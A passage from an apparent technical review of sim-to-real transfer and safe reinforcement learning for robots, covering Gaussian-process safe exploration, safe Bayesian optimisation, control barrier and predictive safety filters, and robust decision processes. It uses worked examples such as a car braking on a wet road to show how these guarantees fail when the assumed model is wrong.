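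Recent systems use the same idea on a larger scale. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone in simulation, measured the remaining errors in its sensing and flight on the real track, and added them to the simulator for further training. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) alternated between training a robot in simulation and having it play against people, whose shots then became new practice tasks. The robot won 13 of 29 matches, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

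These results show that policies trained in simulation can perform very well on real machines. Failed attempts are less likely to be published, so the results don't indicate how often such transfers fail. In both projects, the engineers also knew the task well and adapted the simulator to it.

### Using the simulator to learn how to explore

A simulator that is too inaccurate to produce a good policy can still help the learner collect useful data. Suppose a robot must make 20 correct left-or-right turns to reach a room with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The simulator has the correct corridors but rewards the wrong lever, so the best policy in the simulator always fails in the real building. Without a simulator, the robot would need about a million attempts to reach the room by random turns. If it learns the route in the simulator and then tries both levers in the real room,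 it needs only two attempts.

In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a general method for using a simulator to guide exploration in the real environment. The learner trains a set of policies in the simulator that together reach many different states, runs them in the real environment with some random actions added, and learns the task from the resulting data. For environments with a low-rank transition table, they proved that this method can succeed with polynomially many real samples in cases where directly transferring the simulator's best policy and learning without a simulator would both need exponentially many. They also found substantial gains in simulated robot tasks and on a real robot.

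The guarantee still requires the simulator to be close enough to reality that its exploratory policies also reach the important states in the real environment. If the real building has a locked door at the tenth turn, the robot never gets to the levers. But the method tolerates simulator errors about which actions are best, which are the errors that optimisation tends to exploit.

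## Safety guarantees that depend on a model

A policy trained in a simulator can cause damage when it runs on a real machine, and so can a learner that explores on the machine itself, because it tries untested actions. Safety here means keeping the system within stated limits, such as a maximum angle or a minimum distance to the car ahead, both during learning and in later use. Several methods are proven to do this, and the proofs share one argument. The true system belongs to a known set of possible systems, and the chosen action is safe for every system in that set, so it is safe for the true system.

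A computer can check whether an action is safe for every system in the set, but not whether the set contains the true system. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its designers assume that the friction coefficient between tyres and road is between 0.9 and 1.1. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the product of the friction coefficient and gravitational acceleration, so the car needs at most 22.7 metres to stop. A controller that brakes fully at that distance from a wall is provably safe for the whole set. If the road is wet and the coefficient is 0.7, the car needs 29.2 metres and hits the wall at about 9 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to coefficients in the assumed range.

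In control theory, the *uncertainty set* is the set of systems that a guarantee covers. It is a hard prior unless the method can widen it during operation.

### Exploring within confidence bounds

One way to obtain an uncertainty set is from data. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from a prior model $h$ and write the true next state as

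$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t,u_t) + g(x_t,u_t)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $g$ the unknown error of the model. A Gaussian process, fitted to the measurements so far, gives a prediction $\mu_n$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n$ for every state and action. The method assumes that the true next state is always within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

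The safety check uses a *Lyapunov function* $v$, which works like height in a bowl. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step from below a certain height leads further down, the system can never climb out and eventually reaches the goal. The next height is uncertain, so the learner checks the highest value that the confidence interval allows:

$$v(\mu_n) + L_v\,\beta_n\sigma_n < v(x)$$

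Here $L_v$ limits how fast the height changes with the state. (The full condition also includes a small allowance for states between the checked grid points.) Suppose the current height is 1, the predicted height is 0.8 and $L_v\sigma_n$ is 0.05. The action passes with $\beta_n = 2$, because the highest possible value is 0.9, but fails with $\beta_n = 5$, because that value rises to 1.05.

The learner starts with a policy that is safe near the goal. It measures the system where it is most uncertain, choosing only among actions that pass the check, then refits the Gaussian process and enlarges the safe region. This requires a lot of prior knowledge: a safe starting policy, a suitable Lyapunov function, limits on how abruptly the dynamics can change, and a valid $\beta_n$. The theory sets

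$$\beta_n = B + 4R\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $R$ limits the measurement noise and $\gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ measurements can reveal. $B$ is an upper limit on the *norm* of the model error, a number that grows as a function becomes larger or more wiggly. Data shrink $\sigma_n$, but they do not correct $B$.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on balancing a simulated pendulum upright. Their prior model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy designed from it was safe only for small angles. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region was much larger and remained inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell during learning. However, they fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 because the theoretical intervals were too wide for efficient learning. An interval of two standard deviations gives high confidence at any single state, but the true dynamics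 can fall outside it at some of the thousands of states.

### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when $\beta$ is too small in SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that tunes a controller's settings by trying them on the machine. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to predict the performance of untested settings, and it treats a setting as safe if the lower end of the confidence interval for its performance is above a threshold.

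They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The allowed chance of any unsafe trial in a run was 1%. The last column shows how much of the gap between the safety threshold and the best possible performance the final setting closed.

| How the algorithm judged safety | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
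|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be at most 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be at most 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Norm assumed to be at most 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Limits on slope and noise only (LoSBO) | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The safety guarantee applies to each function separately, so a low average rate of unsafe runs doesn't show that it held. With the norm limit at a quarter of the true value, 0.86% of all runs were unsafe, below the allowed 1%, but on the worst function the rate was 13 times the allowed rate. The average is little help to an engineer, who has only one machine and doesn't know which kind of function it has.

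Overestimating the norm can prevent the algorithm from exploring. With the limit set to twice the true norm, the algorithm was always safe, but in two thirds of runs it could not certify any new setting and never began to explore. Even with the correct limit, it did not explore in 30% of runs. The unsafe versions also scored higher, so a designer who looks only at performance would tend to choose a limit that is too low.

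Fiedler and colleagues argue that, in realistic cases, nobody currently knows how to derive a numerical norm limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Tuning $\beta$ by trial and error does not solve the problem, because an unsafe trial may be the only sign that the value is too small. Every implementation they knew of had used a rule of thumb such as $\beta = 2$, which voids the guarantee.

Their alternative, LoSBO, judges safety from a limit $L$ on the function's slope and a limit $E$ on the noise. After measuring a value $y$ at one setting, it counts another setting at distance $d$ as safe if

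$$y - E - L\,d \ge \text{threshold}$$

With a measurement of 8, a noise limit of 0.5, a slope limit of 2 and a threshold of 5, LoSBO can move up to 1.25 units from the measured point. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers can sometimes derive a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulator. But this limit can also be wrong. If the true slope is up to 4, the value 1.25 units away could be as low as 2.5, which is below the threshold. The LoSBO experiments did not test this case, because the researchers computed the slope limit from the true function and added 10%.

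*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as a norm, and instead estimates the norm from data during the search. The designer no longer has to guess the norm, but the method still needs some assumption, because a few dozen noisy measurements cannot rule out a narrow dip between two of them.

### Correcting a learner's actions with a barrier function

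Another approach lets an ordinary learner choose its actions freely and changes them just before the machine carries them out. A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ is a function of the state that is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The standard condition is

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. For a car that must stay at least 2 metres behind another, $h$ could be the gap minus 2. With a gap of 12 metres and $\eta = 0.1$, the gap may shrink by at most 1 metre in the next step. At 3 metres it may shrink by only 10 centimetres, so the car slows its approach as it nears the limit and never crosses it.

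Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combine this condition with an approximate model of the machine and a Gaussian process for the model's error. At each step, the filter finds the smallest correction $a$ to the learner's action:

$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon\ge 0}\ \|a\| + K\epsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat h(s_{t+1}) - k\,\sigma_h \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t) - \epsilon$$

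The prediction $\hat h$ comes from the model, and $k\sigma_h$ allows for the uncertainty of the Gaussian process. The slack $\epsilon$ is zero when a safe action exists. If the motor is too weak to satisfy the condition, $\epsilon$ becomes positive, and the very large $K$ keeps the violation as small as possible.

In one simulation, the learner had to balance a pendulum without letting it tilt more than 1 radian, using a model that overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. With the filter, the pendulum stayed within the limit throughout learning, while two standard algorithms without the filter violated it severely. In the other simulation, a car had to follow other cars using a crude model of its own dynamics and its neighbours' behaviour. It never collided with the filter on, but almost all trials without the filter ended in a collision. The filter also sped up learning for both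 algorithms on the pendulum and for one of them on the car, because each policy update started from the corrected actions instead of the unsafe ones.

The theory does not fully explain why the pendulum stayed safe. The learned error term depends only on the state, but a wrong mass and length also change how strongly the motor's torque accelerates the rod, in this case by a factor of 2.7. That error depends on the action, so it lies outside the assumed set. The pendulum probably stayed safe because the motor was strong, with a maximum torque more than three times the pull of gravity at the edge of the safe region. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) states openly that its guarantee excludes errors in how strongly the controls act, measurement noise and the effects of acting only at intervals, unless they fit the assumed form of model error.

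Cheng and colleagues also assume that someone has supplied a valid safe region, meaning one that the machine can always stay inside. A list of forbidden positions is not enough. A car 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second is not yet in a forbidden position, but no action can prevent the crash.

If the model's error is small, the damage can be limited. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) gives a formula for a filter whose one-step prediction of $h$ is wrong by at most $e$. In the notation above,

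$$h(s_t) \ge (1-\eta)^t\,h(s_0) - \frac{e}{\eta}\big[1-(1-\eta)^t\big]$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and errors of up to 1 centimetre, the system can end up at most 10 centimetres outside the limit. At that distance, the filter moves it back by 10% of the overshoot at each step, or 1 centimetre, which offsets the largest possible error. A designer who knows $e$ can add it to the required margin to keep the system inside the limit, provided the system can always satisfy the stricter condition.

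### Keeping a way back

A predictive safety filter checks a whole plan instead of a single step. It allows an action only if, according to the model, the machine could then return to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. Similarly, a careful driver overtakes only if there is room to get back in.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, solve the following problem at each step:

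$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{learner}} - u_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathcal X_i,\quad u_i\in\mathcal U_i,\quad x_N\in\mathcal S$$

The sets $\mathcal X_i$ and $\mathcal U_i$ contain the allowed states and actions, and $\mathcal S$ is a terminal region where a known controller keeps the machine safe. The filter applies only $u_0$, then plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one.

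The real machine will drift from the plan because the model is not exact, so the allowed sets shrink with each step ahead. In a pendulum experiment, the limits tighten by 2% at the first step and by 38% at the twentieth. The pendulum had to swing up without going more than 5 degrees past the top, and the terminal region was near the hanging position. With the filter, a simple learner managed this after eight episodes, or 30 simulated seconds, without breaking a limit. The same learner overshot without the filter.

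The method needs a terminal region, a machine that can correct deviations from a plan, and a valid limit on the model's error. Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that for any amount of tightening, the guarantee holds if the error is small enough, but the theorem doesn't give a number. They suggest finding one by simulating systems drawn from the learner's current beliefs. The simulations can show that the margin is too small for the errors the designer expects, but they can't show that a friction term matters if all the simulated systems lack it.

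In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the original filter fail, because the planning problem may then have no solution. They add a version with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the machine back towards states where the original filter works. The repair is sensible, but the machine may be outside its limits in the meantime.

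### Choosing for the worst case

A robust decision process applies the same argument to rewards. For each state and action, the designer specifies a set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities, and the Bellman backup uses the worst of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The resulting policy has the highest value that can be guaranteed across all environments in the set. If the set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.01 from an estimate, the worst distribution differs from the estimate by having one percentage point less probability on the best next state and one more on the worst.

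Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10 if it succeeds and -100 if it fails, while a safe action always gives 5. The estimated failure rate is 2%, and the designer is sure that the true rate is at most 3%. The guaranteed value of the risky action is then $0.97\times 10 - 0.03\times 100 = 6.7$, so a robust learner, which plans for the worst case within that bound, chooses it. If the true rate is 10%, the risky action averages $0.9\times 10 - 0.1\times 100 = -1$, which is 6 less per decision than the safe action.

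A set that is too wide also reduces reward. The risky action beats the safe one as long as its failure rate is below about 4.5%. If a cautious designer allows for a rate of 5%, the risky action's guaranteed value falls to 4.5, below the safe action's 5, and the learner never takes it. If the true rate is 1%, the risky action would have averaged 8.9, so the learner loses 3.9 per decision and won't discover this because it never tries the action.

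Trials can support a 3% limit on the failure rate, but ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes 99 trials in a row without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions of the trials, so successes on a dry floor are no evidence about a wet one.

In longer tasks, the backup can be more pessimistic than the designer intended because it uses the worst case for each state and action separately. If a vehicle's friction is constant but unknown, the backup may use low friction when the vehicle brakes and high friction when it needs to coast, although no single surface has both. The designer can avoid this by requiring one friction value throughout, but the worst case is then usually much harder to compute.

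The pendulum experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues also tests this kind of planning on a small scale. Their policy update minimises an upper bound on cost under the uncertain dynamics, an approach they compare to a robust decision process.

### Filters tested with a wrong model

Recent experiments have tested how well filters cope with changing conditions and wrong models. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained a neural network to estimate whether a car can still stay on the track from its current state, despite disturbances up to a stated size. The filter takes the tyres' friction coefficient as an input. In simulation, when given the correct coefficient, it kept the car on 11 unfamiliar tracks at coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. The test was harsh because the controller beneath the filter was designed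 to drive too fast and leave the track.

The filter kept a full-size car within the allowed corridor in every session, even near the limit of the car's grip. But Sahin and colleagues point out that a filter designed for more grip than the road provides can overestimate the set of states from which the car can recover.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a direct test of a wrong friction value. The planner and filter both assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. The table shows the results on 16 obstacle layouts when the real coefficient was lower.

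| True friction coefficient | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached goal, planner alone | Reached goal, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter seems worth having even when the model is wrong, though 16 layouts are too few to be sure how large the effect is.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. *V-OCBF* (2025) tested a simulated ground vehicle with random noise of up to 20% of the possible control action and found only a mild loss of safety. But the noise averaged zero, so its effects tended to cancel out over time. A wrong mass or friction coefficient shifts the prediction in the same direction whenever the machine repeats a movement.

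Widening the margin does not always help. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter on a simulated two-legged walker that did not fit the filter's assumptions. The filter cut the violation rate from 77.8% to 37.0%, but a method that only penalised violations during training reduced it to 3.34%, with slightly higher rewards.

The filter had estimated its prediction error at about 0.7 and added this to the required margin. At a barrier value of 0.2 with $\eta = 0.5$, the predicted next value would have to be at least 0.8, which may be physically impossible in one step, in which case the filter has to use its slack. Once the walker was well outside the safe region, the required value became negative and almost any action satisfied the condition, so the filter stopped working when it was most needed.

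Excessive caution can also cause violations. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) trained five versions of a filter that hands control to a learned backup policy when danger seems close. One version had a violation rate of 2%, while the most cautious version had a rate of 22%. The most cautious version switched to the backup too often, which probably took the system into situations unlike those in its training data. To address this, the paper combines several versions and tests the combined filter under the conditions of actual use. The test gives a statistical guarantee that doesn't rely on the model, but the guarantee holds only while those conditions stay the same.

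Failures on hardware are rarer in the literature, and researchers do not always trace them to a cause. *Neural Barriers* (2026) traces such a failure to a learned model of the error that was too inaccurate. In its physical experiments, an adaptive barrier filter from earlier work relied on this model and broke the safety limits when the dynamics changed sharply. The paper's own method, which learns the error with a neural network, came much closer to staying within the limits.

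*ORN-CBF* (2025) reports that on a real ground robot, the barrier value sometimes dipped slightly below zero because of model error and measurement noise. The robot still avoided collisions because the designers had added a small buffer around each obstacle. A later account of such tests, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), lists the conditions the proof requires: stationary obstacles, an accurate model, complete measurements of the state, a valid barrier and no use of the slack. The buffer protected the robot when these conditions failed, so the robot's safety depended on the buffer as well as the theorem.

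### Noticing a wrong model in time

A machine can compare its model's predictions with what happens and become more careful when they disagree. This works well if the error shows up before it matters, but on the wet road it shows up too late. A car cruising at constant speed uses little of its grip, so models with friction coefficients of 0.7 and 1.0 predict almost the same motion. The difference becomes visible when the car brakes hard, and by then it is already braking as hard as it can. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid.

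One answer is to keep every model that the recent data have not ruled out. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, give the filter a bank of up to 250,000 candidate models. At each step, it does the following:

1. Compare each model's recent predictions with the measured states, over a short window of time.
2. Keep all models whose total error is within a set tolerance of the smallest.
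3. Find the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the barrier condition for every model that remains.

With a tolerance of zero, the filter uses only the best-fitting model, and with a very large tolerance it plans for every model in the bank. On the wet road, a moderate tolerance would keep all the friction values while the car cruises, because they all fit. The car would then start braking early enough for the lowest of them. It stops in time if that value is 0.7, but if it is 0.8, the car allows 25.5 metres for braking and needs 3.6 metres more.

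The guarantee therefore depends on the bank always containing a model that does not overstate how safe the system is, and on a tolerance wide enough to keep that model. The designer cannot calculate the right tolerance in advance. In AL-Sunni and colleagues' simulations of a drone with an unknown load and sudden reversals of wind, the drone reached the goal safely from every starting point when it used their filter. Other adaptive and robust filters succeeded in between 0 and 88% of cases. The researchers also ran the method on a small real drone and a model race car.

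Any method that learns from recent data needs time to react. If the window in this filter covers one second, measurements from before a sudden change still count for up to a second, and in that time a car at 20 metres per second covers most of its stopping distance. In the physical experiments of *Neural Barriers*, a network that learned only during operation took about 35 seconds of a 150-second run to begin predicting the model error closely. The same delay affects the robust learner that assumed a failure rate of at most 3%. Three failures in 20 trials would be strong evidence against that limit, since a 3% rate would produce them only about 2% of the time, but the learner would already have lost 300 by then.

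Some errors are hard to detect because they depend on a quantity that no sensor measures. In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) study joints whose friction depends on their recent motion through such a quantity. Two moments with identical positions and speeds can then require different torques, and the standard proofs for adaptive controllers no longer apply. The researchers give their controller a short history of the motion, which helped when the friction's memory was short. When the memory was long, four of their ten training runs failed.

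Another kind of adaptation keeps the model fixed and changes the assumed size of the disturbances. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) treats model error as one more disturbance and adjusts the allowance for disturbances while the controller runs. In simulation, the controller coped with random errors of up to 0.1 in every model coefficient at about the same cost as with an exact model. The method limits only the average rate of violations, which may be enough for a building that sometimes gets a degree too warm but not for a surgical robot.

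When a check fails, the machine needs a safe backup action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a system that monitors how uncertain its learned model is about the result of that action and halts the robot if the uncertainty stays too high. In the paper's example, a robot arm pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. Stopping is usually harmless there, but a drone in flight or a car on a motorway has no equally simple option.

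A fallback controller protects the machine only if it doesn't share the filter's mistake. Engineers often design both with the same model. The predictive filter, for example, computes its escape plan from the equation it uses for everything else. *Physical AI* recommends that the component that checks an action fail for different reasons than the one that proposes it. A simple controller tested on the real machine in bad conditions meets this standard better than a sophisticated one tested only in simulation. It still has to take over early enough. On the wet road, no controller can stop the car in time once it is less than 29.2 metres from the wall.
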